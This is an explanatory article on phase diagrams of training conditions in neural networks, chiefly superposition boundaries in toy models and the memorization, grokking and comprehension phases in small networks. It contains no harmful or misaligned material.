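# Phase diagrams over training conditions as explanations of what neural networks learn

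## What is a phase diagram of training conditions?

A phase diagram of training conditions is a map of what neural networks learn under different settings. Each axis is a quantity that researchers fix before training, such as the amount of data, and each region covers the settings that produce one kind of trained network. Physicists developed phase diagrams to chart the states of materials. Machine-learning researchers now draw them for neural networks, usually small ones trained on artificial tasks, where training many copies takes little compute and researchers can sometimes work out what each copy computes.

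### The diagram of water

The most familiar phase diagram is that of water, with temperature on one axis and pressure on the other. Each point represents a temperature and a pressure, and its label gives the state (ice, liquid or vapour) that water settles into under those conditions. Temperature and pressure are the control parameters, the quantities an experimenter sets. To tell the states apart, the experimenter measures another quantity, which physicists call the order parameter. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives density as the order parameter for the change between liquid and gas, and magnetization for a magnet. A phase is a region of the diagram where the material is in one state, and a phase boundary is the line where the state changes.

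When water boils in an open pot, its density falls more than a thousandfold at a single temperature. Such a jump marks a first-order transition. Liquid and vapour each have a free energy, and water at a fixed temperature and pressure settles into the state with the lower one. That state is the liquid below the boiling point and the vapour above it, and at the boiling point the two free energies are equal. The density jumps because a different state now has the lower free energy, and neither state has to change much for this to happen. Work on neural networks relies heavily on the same picture, with the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) in place of the free energy.

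On water's phase diagram, the boundary between liquid and vapour ends at a critical point, at about 374 °C, where the difference in density between the two falls to zero. Changing the temperature and pressure along a path around that point turns liquid into vapour without a jump in density. Two regions with different names on a phase diagram may therefore differ only in degree.

Strictly, though, no finite amount of water has a phase transition, as Kadanoff argues. The free energy comes from the logarithm of a sum with one term, $e^{-H/T}$, for each configuration of the particles, where $H$ is the configuration's energy and $T$ the temperature. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth, and so is its logarithm, so the free energy has no sudden breaks. The curves steepen as the number of particles grows, but they jump only when the number is infinite. A fast but smooth change is called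 a crossover.

The distinction hardly matters for a glass of water, which has some $10^{25}$ molecules, but it might matter for a network with a few hundred weights. The argument concerns averages at a temperature above zero, however. The lowest of several loss curves can switch from one curve to another at an exact point in a system of any size. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) compare the losses of rival solutions in this way in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and they use "phase change" for any discontinuous change rather than in the infinite-size sense.

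### How researchers draw one for a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples and changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. The learning rate sets the size of those steps. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, so a large weight lasts only if it keeps lowering the loss. The data fraction is the share of all possible examples used for training, and the rest serve as a test. A network that fits its training examples but does badly on the test has memorized, while one that does well on both has generalized. Some networks memorize first and generalize much later with no change in the settings, which researchers call grokking.

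In a phase diagram of training conditions, the control parameters are the settings that vary from run to run while everything else stays fixed. The researcher chooses a grid of values for these settings and trains one or more networks in each cell, starting from random weights. The researcher then measures an order parameter for each trained network and sorts the networks into kinds by a stated criterion. Colouring each cell by its kind gives the diagram.

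Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) drew a phase diagram in *Towards Understanding Grokking* for a network that adds two numbers from 0 to 9. Ignoring order, there are 55 such sums, and they trained on 45 and held back 10. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay of the decoder, the part of the network that turns its learned vectors for the two numbers into an answer. For each pair of settings, they trained for up to 100,000 steps and recorded how many steps the network took to reach 90% accuracy on the training sums and on the held-back sums. They used these two counts to sort each pair of settings into one of four phases, with a lag of 1,000 steps between the two as the cutoff between prompt and delayed generalization.

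The cut-offs between phases are conventions, so the position of a boundary on the diagram depends partly on how networks behave and partly on the criterion used to classify them. For example, a network that would have generalized at step 110,000 is classified as memorizing, and lags of 990 and 1,010 steps get different colours.

Other diagrams rest on measurements of the weights themselves. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Among the vectors that stand for words, for example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen", as if gender were a direction. Feature sparsity, $S$, is the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. Elhage and colleagues built a small network that squeezes $n$ features through a layer of only $m$ dimensions and then reconstructs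 them. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$ in that layer, and they measured two things about it:

- its length $\|W_i\|$, which is near 1 if the network stores the feature and near 0 if it does not;
- its overlap with the other features, $\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2$, where the hat marks a vector rescaled to length 1. The overlap is zero when the feature has its direction to itself.

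At most $m$ features can have perpendicular directions in $m$ dimensions. With more than $m$ features, some directions have to overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains for the same model. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

For their first map, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks per cell, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. This reduces the noise from unlucky starts, but it also hides some of the cases in which training ended with a worse solution. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) applies the same two measurements to networks that divide the work among several subnetworks, or experts, and maps each expert separately.

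Temperature and pressure are natural axes for water, but axes are harder to choose for neural networks. Networks have dozens of settings, many of which have the same effect. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. Their networks have $m$ hidden units that pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero (ReLU units). Three settings fix the starting point: the spread $\beta_1$ of the output weights, the spread $\beta_2$ of the input weights, and a number $\alpha$ that divides the network's output. Rescaling the equations of training leaves only two combinations that matter apart from the speed of training, $\kappa = \beta_1\beta_2/\alpha$ and $\kappa' = \beta_1/\beta_2$.

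Even these make poor axes. Two much-studied schemes let $\alpha$ grow as $\sqrt{m}$ and as $m$, with the other settings fixed. In very wide networks $\kappa$ goes to zero under both, yet the networks train quite differently. So Luo and colleagues used the rates at which $\kappa$ and $\kappa'$ shrink as the network widens:

$$\gamma = \lim_{m\to\infty} -\frac{\log \kappa}{\log m}, \qquad \gamma' = \lim_{m\to\infty} -\frac{\log \kappa'}{\log m}.$$

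On the first axis, the two schemes are now at $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The order parameter is how far the input weights move during training, relative to their starting size. As width goes to infinity, this relative distance goes to zero in one phase and to infinity in the other, and stays finite on the line between them. The infinite-width limit makes this boundary exact, as the limit of infinitely many particles does in physics. A map made only from finite networks has no such limit to define an exact boundary.

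### Modular addition and its Fourier circuit

A common task in grokking research is modular addition: given $a$ and $b$, find $a + b \bmod p$, the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $p$. Clocks add hours this way with $p = 12$, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used $p = 113$, which gives $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ pairs. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used in today's language models, on 30% of the pairs with a weight decay of 1. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but it did badly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

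They also worked out how the trained network gets its answers. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation, and the circuit here does addition by rotation:

1. The network turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. This puts each number at an angle on a circle. The network uses only a few frequencies $k$; in the run they studied most closely these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
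2. Its middle layers multiply these values and combine them by the school identity $\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$, and its counterpart for the sine, where $\theta = w_k a$ is the angle for $a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$ the angle for $b$. The two angles have now been added, and because a circle closes on itself, the remainder takes care of itself.
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output layer computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.
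4. It adds up the results for all the frequencies and picks the $c$ with the highest total.

The last step needs more than one frequency. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The same answer scores −0.990 at $k = 35$, so summing the scores over frequencies rules it out.

The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%. Networks trained from other random starts used different frequencies but the same algorithm. Knowing a mechanism in this sense means knowing the parts of a trained network and the operations by which they produce its behaviour.

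### A boundary on the map and a jump within a run

People call two different things in these experiments phase transitions. One is the late jump in test accuracy, which happens within a single run at fixed settings and is plotted against time. Nanda and colleagues split one such run into three stages. The network memorized the training data until epoch 1,400, built the Fourier circuit until epoch 9,400, and then removed the memorized solution until epoch 14,000. Test performance jumped only in the last stage, though the circuit had been growing gradually for thousands of epochs. The researchers tracked this growth by measuring the loss with all frequencies removed except those the circuit uses.

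The other change appears only when one compares runs. Their networks did not grok within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs. They grokked when trained on 30% to 50%, and generalized straight away when trained on 60% or more. The data fraction is the axis of this phase diagram, and the values where the outcome changes are the phase boundaries.

Very clean water can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing and then suddenly turn to ice, with no change in the surrounding temperature. The phase diagram shows that ice is the stable state at that temperature, but it doesn't show when freezing will start, and it leaves out the supercooled liquid. Training diagrams separate the final state from the time needed to reach it less cleanly, because each run stops when its training budget runs out. The networks with 10% and 20% of the data may have been across a real boundary, or some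 of them may just have needed more time.

### From statistical physics to trained networks

Physicists were studying learning this way decades before transformers existed. Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025), in *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, trace the approach back at least to the Hopfield model, a network that stores memories. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner calculated how many random examples a large single-layer network can fit and found a sharp limit of two per weight. In 1990, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung showed in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that when the weights can take only discrete values, the error on new examples can drop discontinuously to zero. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treated training as a random process with a temperature, which gives networks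 the same kind of probability distribution that Gibbs had used for configurations of particles. They found that if no network of the given design can represent the rule exactly, there can be phases like those of a spin glass, a disordered magnet, with many equally good solutions separated by high barriers. The 2020 map by Luo and colleagues was the first for two-layer ReLU networks. The 2022 diagrams for grokking by Liu and colleagues and for superposition by Elhage and colleagues concern what a network has learned and not only how its weights move. Park and colleagues continue the older tradition. They put the ratio of learning rate to batch size on one axis, as a temperature, and the spread of the initial weights on the other, and derive boundaries that agree well with their simulations.

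### Explaining a mechanism or locating it

Elhage and colleagues claim that their diagram explains why some neurons respond to a single feature and others to many unrelated ones. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues can describe the circuit in detail, including its frequencies, but say they have no general theory to predict when the transition to it will happen.

A phase diagram can show when a change occurs without showing why. The diagram for water shows that ice, unlike most solids, melts at a lower temperature under pressure. This happens because ice is less dense than liquid water, since hydrogen bonds hold its molecules in an open lattice, but the diagram charts only temperature and pressure. A map of training conditions may likewise show when a network learns a mechanism without explaining the mechanism. Or it may explain more, because researchers can sometimes calculate the boundary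 from the competing solutions themselves.

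## When does a network store more features than it has dimensions?

Superposition is a good place to start calculating phase boundaries because its smallest case has only two features and one dimension, and a page of algebra gives the loss for each way of storing the features. The calculation uses a model built by Elhage and colleagues, and most later work on superposition studies variations of that model.

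### A network that compresses and rebuilds

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1. The $m$-dimensional layer $h$ and the reconstruction $x'$ are

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions $W_i$. The network uses the same directions to write features into $h$ and to read them out again. The biases $b$ are adjustable constants, one per output. Training lowers the expected squared error

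$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how heavily an error on feature $i$ counts. Training draws fresh inputs at every step, since a network with only a few examples may store the examples instead of the features. Because the researchers invent the features, they can check which ones the network has stored. Nobody has such a list for a language model.

The number of features the network stores depends on their sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of decreasing importance, with two dimensions to hold them. When the features were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.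 A purely linear network, with no ReLU, does not store more features than it has dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, it kept the five most important features whatever the sparsity.

### Why a linear network never shares

The linear case is simple enough to solve. Suppose that the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The expected loss is then

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_i\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

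The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit, falls as the directions approach length 1. The second sum is the interference, which grows as directions overlap.

With two features and one dimension, $W$ is a pair of numbers $[w_1, w_2]$. Let the importances be 1 and $r$, with $r$ at most 1, and let the second feature take a share $t$ of the dimension, so that $w_1^2 = 1 - t$ and $w_2^2 = t$. The loss is then $r + (1-r)t$. It is lowest at $t = 0$, where the network ignores the second feature, and even at $r = 1$ sharing the dimension doesn't lower the loss. With any number of features, a linear network does best by keeping the $m$ most important ones. Making all the features rarer doesn't help, because it lowers the benefit and the interference in the same proportion.

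With a ReLU, the benefit of storing a second feature is no longer proportional to the error it adds. In the antipodal solution $W = [1, -1]$, the hidden value is $h = x_1 - x_2$. When only the first feature is active, the two readouts are $x_1$ and $-x_1$. The second should be zero, but a linear network would output $-x_1$. The ReLU sets it to zero, so errors occur only when both features are active. If each feature is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the benefit of storing a second feature is roughly proportional to $p$ and the added error to $p^2$, so the benefit is larger when $p$ is small enough.

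Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, quantify the difference between linear and ReLU readouts for features that are either 0 or 1. The best linear readout of the antipodal code recovers half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the network recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance, which approaches 1 as $p$, the probability that a feature is 1, approaches 0.

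For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into terms for inputs with one active feature, with two, and so on. At high sparsity the term for one active feature dominates. In that term, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, which explains why stored features tend to point away from one another. Positive overlaps still add to the loss, though a slightly negative bias can cancel small ones.

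### Deriving a boundary by hand

Elhage and colleagues mapped the case of two features and one dimension, training ten networks for each point on the map. One axis is the importance of the second feature, which varies from 0.1 to 10 while the importance of the first stays at 1. The other axis is how often the features are active, from always to one input in a hundred. The map has three regions, in which the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both as an antipodal pair, meaning that they point in opposite directions along the single dimension.

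Three averages are enough to derive the boundary of the antipodal region. A feature's mean is $p/2$, its mean square is $p/3$, and the smaller of two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 has a mean square of $1/6$. As before, $r \le 1$ is the importance of the second feature.

1. Suppose the network drops the second feature, with $W = [1, 0]$. It rebuilds the first feature perfectly. For the second it can only output a constant, and the best constant is the mean, $p/2$, which the bias supplies. The remaining error is the feature's variance, so this solution costs $r\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right)$.
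2. Suppose instead that it stores both features, with $W = [1, -1]$ and zero bias. The outputs are $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and both are right unless both features are active. When they are, the larger feature comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Both outputs are therefore off by the smaller value, and this solution costs $(1 + r)\frac{p^2}{6}$.

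The two costs are equal at

$$p = \frac{4r}{2 + 5r}.$$

The antipodal pair has the lower loss below this value. The boundary is at $4/7$, or about 0.57, for equally important features, and at 0.16 when the second feature is one-tenth as important as the first. When $r$ is very small, the boundary is close to $p = 2r$, so with an importance ratio of one to a hundred, the network stores both features only if each is active in less than about 2% of inputs. If the second feature is the more important one, $1/r$ replaces $r$. On the map, superposition fills a wedge that widens as features get sparser, with its tip at equal importance and $p = 0.57$. Above the boundary, the network keeps only the more important feature.

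As $p$ passes through the boundary, the loss curves of the two solutions cross, so a different solution now has the lower loss, though neither solution itself changes. At $r = 1$, as $p$ rises, the slope of the lower curve drops from 0.38 to 0.05 at the crossing, and one of the two weights jumps to zero. This makes the transition first-order, like boiling. Elhage and colleagues also compared the losses of these solutions, and the resulting map shows the same kind of sharp change as the map from training.

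Near the boundary, though, at $p = 0.57$, the antipodal solution recovers only half of each feature's variance, so the network stores two features poorly instead of one perfectly. At $p = 0.1$, the antipodal solution recovers 95%.

The boundary also depends on how large the features' values are when they are active. If features are either 0 or 1, two that share a dimension cancel completely whenever both are active, so sharing adds more error. Shi and colleagues find that the curves for such features cross at $p = 1/2$ if the network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs the mean, as in the derivation above, they cross at $p = 1/3$.

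### Solutions missing from the list

A comparison like this covers only the candidates somebody thought of. It is also biased towards sharp boundaries. Each candidate has fixed weights, so the best candidate can only change abruptly, even where the true optimum changes smoothly.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind tested this in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He calculated the exact loss for any weights in a model with two features, one dimension and no biases. He found that one of the transitions is continuous, with the best weights shifting gradually from one solution to the other as the sparsity changes. McGrath thinks this explains a blurry patch on the map near the point where the three regions meet.

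McGrath also found a solution missing from the original list. When the features are dense and both are important, the best weights can be close to $[1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2}]$. The network then stores little more than the sum of the two features and can't distinguish them, so he called this the "confused feature" regime. By the usual two measurements it would look like superposition, because each direction has a length of 0.71 and the two overlap. But when the features are equally important, it recovers only half of each one's variance, whatever the sparsity. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition can exclude such cases because it requires both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder recover every feature to within a stated tolerance.

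The switch between the antipodal and confused solutions is a real jump. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS* (the initials stand for toy models of superposition), located it for two equally important features without biases. The best antipodal weights are $\pm\sqrt{(3+5S)/(2+6S)}$, slightly longer than 1, and the two losses are equal at

$$S = \frac{3 + 4\sqrt{14}}{43} \approx 0.418,$$

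which means $p \approx 0.582$. The hand-derived value of 0.57 is about 2% too low. The two numbers are comparable because, at equal importance, the confused solution has exactly the same loss as dropping one feature and outputting its mean.

For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four solutions: drop the extra feature, drop one of the others, pair the extra feature with one of the others, or pair the other two and give the extra feature its own dimension. They left out a fifth, which spreads all three features at 120° to one another. This omission seems harmless when the features are equally important. With directions of length 1 and zero biases, the triangle has a loss of $\frac{3}{8}p^2 + \frac{1}{8}p^3$, while an antipodal pair plus a feature with its own dimension has a loss of $\frac{1}{3}p^2$, which is always lower. Checking all the arrangements of several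 hundred features this way would be infeasible.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions and found that superposition takes many forms. The fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied clustered at 1/2 for antipodal pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms (a cube with one face twisted by 45°). They compare this variety to the many crystal forms of ice. In a smaller network, they started with five features in a pentagon and made one of them rarer. The pentagon stretched at first, then suddenly collapsed into two antipodal pairs that left out the rare feature. This transition is also first-order, because the loss curves of the two shapes cross at that point.

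### Dividing up the dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, replaced the list of candidates with an optimization over every way of dividing the dimensions. They define the capacity of a feature as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

This is the same fraction of a dimension that Elhage and colleagues measured. It is 1 for a feature with a direction to itself, 1/2 for each member of an antipodal pair of equal length, and 0 for a feature the network doesn't represent. The capacities add up to at most $m$, the number of dimensions.

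At the lowest loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot reduce the loss further. All the features that share dimensions therefore have the same marginal benefit, meaning the fall in loss from a little more capacity. A feature whose marginal benefit is still above that common level at $C_i = 1$ gets its own dimension, and one whose marginal benefit is below it even at $C_i = 0$ gets no capacity. Spreading capacity across features lowers the loss more than concentrating it if capacity has diminishing returns. If returns are increasing, giving one feature a whole dimension lowers the loss more than giving two features half each, so every feature gets a full dimension or none.

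To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues switched to a task that they could solve exactly. Their network must compute $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, using fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares its input. The $x_i$ are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and the only other property of them that matters is the fourth moment $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, also known as the kurtosis. It is large for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally far from it, as sparse features are. Once the lengths of the directions take their best values, the marginal benefit of capacity is

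$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i}\right)^2.$$

If $k$ is above 3, the benefit falls as $C_i$ grows, and features of similar importance share dimensions. If $k$ is below 3, the benefit rises as $C_i$ grows, and features never share dimensions. For features that are uniform around zero when active, $k = 9/(5p)$, so sharing begins once $p$ falls below 0.6. This threshold is close to 0.57, but the similarity probably means little because the two networks do different tasks with different features.

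The solution gives both edges of the sharing region. For $N$ features, one with importance $V$ and the rest with importance 1, the network ignores the odd one out when

$$V \le \frac{2(N-1)}{(k-3)m + 2(N-1)}$$

and gives it its own dimension when

$$V \ge \frac{(k-1)(N-1)}{(k-3)(m-1) + 2(N-1)}.$$

For six features in three dimensions, the case that Scherlis and colleagues plotted, the formulas give these values:

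| Probability of being active, $p$ | Kurtosis, $k$ | Ignored at or below $V$ = | Own dimension at or above $V$ = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.018 | 2.5 |

Sparsity mostly helps a network store unimportant features that it would otherwise drop. It has much less effect on whether important features share dimensions, since a feature 2.5 times as important as the others keeps its own dimension no matter how sparse they all are.

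For dense features the capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as $V$ passes 1, while for sparse features it rises steadily across the sharing region. The line of jumps ends at $k = 3$, much as the boundary between liquid and vapour ends at water's critical point. Scherlis and colleagues note this resemblance, but they also note that their solution has kinks at the edges of the sharing region, which an ordinary critical point wouldn't produce.

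This smooth onset differs from the jump in the hand derivation, and a similar difference appears in training. When Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network, capacity changed gradually in their quadratic network but stayed near 1/2 over a large region in the original model. This is probably because the original model sorts features into small separate groups that must each fill a whole number of dimensions, as an antipodal pair fills one. With six features in three dimensions, the original model also kept features in superposition when they were orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which the table above rules out for the quadratic network. The threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic task, but the marginal-benefit rule is fairly general, since it assumes only that more capacity never hurts and that every division of capacity is possible.

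### From storing some features to storing all

When features are sparse enough, it is always worthwhile for some of them to share dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* shows this for any number of features by starting from a network without superposition and adding one more feature, antipodal to a stored one. The benefit is proportional to $p$ and the harm to $p^2$, as with two features. How many features the network will store remains open.

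The paper answers this for the original model with 10,000 features, all equally important and equally frequent, of which 50 are active in an average input. The swept condition is the width $m$. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of appreciable length and the other with lengths close to zero. The features are interchangeable, so chance presumably decides which ones the network drops. Wider networks store more of them, until at a critical width they store them all. To count the stored features, the paper uses

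$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \|W_i\|^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \|W_i\|^4},$$

which equals the number of stored features if their directions all have the same length and the rest are zero. The order parameter $R/n$ rises to 1 without a jump, so this transition is continuous, even though each single feature is more or less either in or out.

The critical width comes from comparing what a feature costs in each group. A dropped feature costs about its own variance, whatever the width. A stored feature picks up noise from all the other active features that overlap with it, and this noise grows with $\bar{E}$, the average number of active features, and shrinks as the network widens. The two costs are comparable at

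$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}.$$

With 50 active features out of 10,000, the right-hand side is about 265. The argument does not determine a constant factor of order one, which depends on how much active features vary in strength. So a few hundred dimensions should be roughly enough for 10,000 features, as long as few of them are active at once. If some features are rarer than others, the network stores the rarest last, and the critical width increases.

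This derivation is less rigorous than the one for two features because it treats the noise as normally distributed and assumes that the overlaps are as small as geometry allows. The boundary is sharp only in the limit where $\bar{E}$ and $m$ are large and $n is much larger still. Even so, a numerical version of the theory matches trained networks well in how many features they store and where the boundary lies as $\bar{E}$ varies.

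### Weight decay as a dial

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that weight decay, a training setting, matters as well as the data's sparsity and importance and the network's width. They used nearly the same model, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The frequency of the $i$-th feature was proportional to $1/i$. They varied the weight decay from 1 to −1. A negative value means weight growth, which in their version pulls every feature's vector towards length 1.

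The order parameter was the share of features with a length above 1/2. Most lengths were close to either 0 or 1, so the choice of cutoff hardly matters. Networks trained with strong weight decay stored about as many features as they had dimensions, while those trained with little or negative weight decay stored nearly all 1,000. The share changed smoothly between these extremes, and steeper or flatter frequency curves gave the same pattern. A map with only sparsity and importance on its axes is therefore a slice through a larger map, at one value of weight decay.

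The results for negative weight decay are less informative than those for positive weight decay. Negative weight decay pushes every feature towards length 1, and the order parameter counts features longer than 1/2, so the procedure largely guarantees a high count. For positive weight decay, a plausible explanation is that storing a rarer feature reduces the loss less, while weight decay is just as strong, so the network drops rare features first. Liu, Liu and Gore don't derive a phase boundary, and they say they have not solved the model rigorously.

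Liu, Liu and Gore show that the amount of superposition affects performance. With little superposition, the loss is close to the value predicted from the total frequency of the dropped features. With a lot, the loss comes from overlaps and falls roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency curves. They also examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature. The squared overlaps again fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on width fell as $m^{-0.91}$. They conclude that language models are strongly superposed, but leave open why this happens without any weight growth.

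### Which boundaries come from theory

In the original ReLU model, the exact results cover two features, and the result for thousands of features needs an approximation. For most feature counts in between, the evidence comes from trained networks, which can be misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that networks with very sparse features can look superposed merely because training stopped too early.

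| Boundary | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two equal features in one dimension, no biases ($p \approx 0.582$) | Derived exactly by Gerraty |
| Two unequal features in one dimension ($p = 4r/(2+5r)$) | Derived by comparing chosen solutions, as Elhage and colleagues did |
| Ignored, shared or dedicated, in the quadratic network | Derived exactly by Scherlis and colleagues |
| Some features stored or all of them ($m^* \sim \bar{E}\log(n/\bar{E})$) | Derived approximately, up to a constant, in *Emergent phases of superposition* |
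| Pentagon or two antipodal pairs | Observed in training by Elhage and colleagues, who confirmed that the loss curves cross |
| Weak or strong superposition as weight decay varies | Only observed, by Liu, Liu and Gore |

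## When does a network memorize, and when does it generalize late?

Researchers draw superposition maps by measuring a network's weights, but most maps of grokking record only how accurate the network becomes and when. Liu and colleagues sorted networks into four phases this way, and later studies have used the same phases, sometimes with different definitions.

### The four phases

Liu and colleagues define the phases as follows:

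| Phase | Training accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Test accuracy above 90% within 100,000 steps | Less than 1,000 steps between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memorization | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Confusion | No | No | Does not apply |

A network in the comprehension phase generalizes promptly, and one in the confusion phase fails to fit even its training data. The criteria for the phases use only accuracy, so they can't show whether a "memorizing" network stores its examples. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, point out that memorization has no precise operational definition and that researchers often infer it from high training accuracy and low test accuracy.

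The cutoffs can also be stricter than they look. The addition task has only ten test sums, so exceeding 90% accuracy means getting all ten right. A run that would otherwise count as grokking is classified as memorization if it keeps getting one sum wrong.

### Addition and permutations

In the addition task, the network learns a position on a line for each number from 0 to 9. It adds the positions of the two inputs and passes the total to the decoder, which produces the answer. If the positions end up evenly spaced, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 give the same total, so a decoder that has learned one of these sums also gets the other right. If the positions stay irregular, the decoder has to learn each sum separately, and learning one doesn't help it with sums it has never seen.

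Liu and colleagues first varied two learning rates, one for the positions and one for the decoder, each between 0.00001 and 0.01. Networks with a fast decoder and slow positions memorized, presumably because the decoder fitted the training sums before the positions became regular. Networks with a very slow decoder and fast positions generalized, but only after a long time. Networks reached comprehension only when the positions learned faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

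They then fixed the learning rate of the positions at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. All four phases appeared. When the decoder's learning rate was high, networks memorized if weight decay was weak and ended in the confusion phase if it was strong. The grokking phase lay between comprehension and memorization.

The layout was similar for permutations. There are six ways to reorder three objects, so there are 36 ordered pairs of reorderings, and doing both reorderings in a pair is equivalent to doing one of the six. Liu and colleagues trained on 24 pairs and tested on the other 12. The network learned a 3 × 3 matrix for each reordering and multiplied the two matrices before passing their product to the decoder.

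Liu and colleagues call the shared layout universal, which seems too strong for these maps. Both tasks use nearly the same design, and in both the researchers built the right operation, such as addition, into the network, so the decoder did not have to learn it.

With a slow decoder, small batches (few examples per step) led to grokking, and large batches led to comprehension. Starting the positions closer together also led to comprehension, while weight decay on the positions made little difference.

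### A transformer and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues also ran a less artificial test, training a transformer to add modulo 53. It represented each number as a 256-dimensional vector instead of a position on a line, and it had no built-in addition. When they trained the vectors and the decoder with the same settings, the network grokked. Some weight decay on the decoder made it generalize much sooner. They report no such benefit in the toy model and suspect, though they did not test this, that the number of dimensions explains the difference. A decoder that reads 256 dimensions can fit the training pairs in many ways, so weight decay may help by favoring a simpler one.

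Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had an even larger effect. With enough dropout, the transformer generalized in under 1,000 steps and the grokking phase disappeared.

Liu and colleagues also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but they had to train on 1,000 images instead of the usual 50,000 and enlarge the network's starting weights. They also lowered the test accuracy required for comprehension to 60%. Treating the last layer as the decoder, they varied its learning rate and the network's weight decay. Confusion appeared where both were high. As the two settings fell, comprehension came next, then grokking, and finally memorization.

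In the toy model, networks memorized when the decoder learned fast, whereas on MNIST they memorized when the last layer learned slowly and weight decay was low. The MNIST networks may therefore have just needed more time. In a published replication, *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023) reproduced the toy diagrams and saw similar behaviour on MNIST, but they argue that the original MNIST memorization phase is really grokking with an even longer delay. With a wider range of settings, they also found another area of memorization that the original diagram did not show.

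The replication depended on help from the original researchers, because the paper did not state the toy model's activation function or the batch size for MNIST. Since batch size can change a network's phase in the toy model, readers could not be sure of reproducing the MNIST phase diagram from the paper alone.

### Is grokking a sign of poor tuning?

Grokking lies between comprehension and memorization in the phase diagram, which Liu and colleagues take as a hint that it comes from badly tuned settings. They have good evidence that tuning can remove the delay in generalization, since weight decay and dropout each removed it in the transformer.

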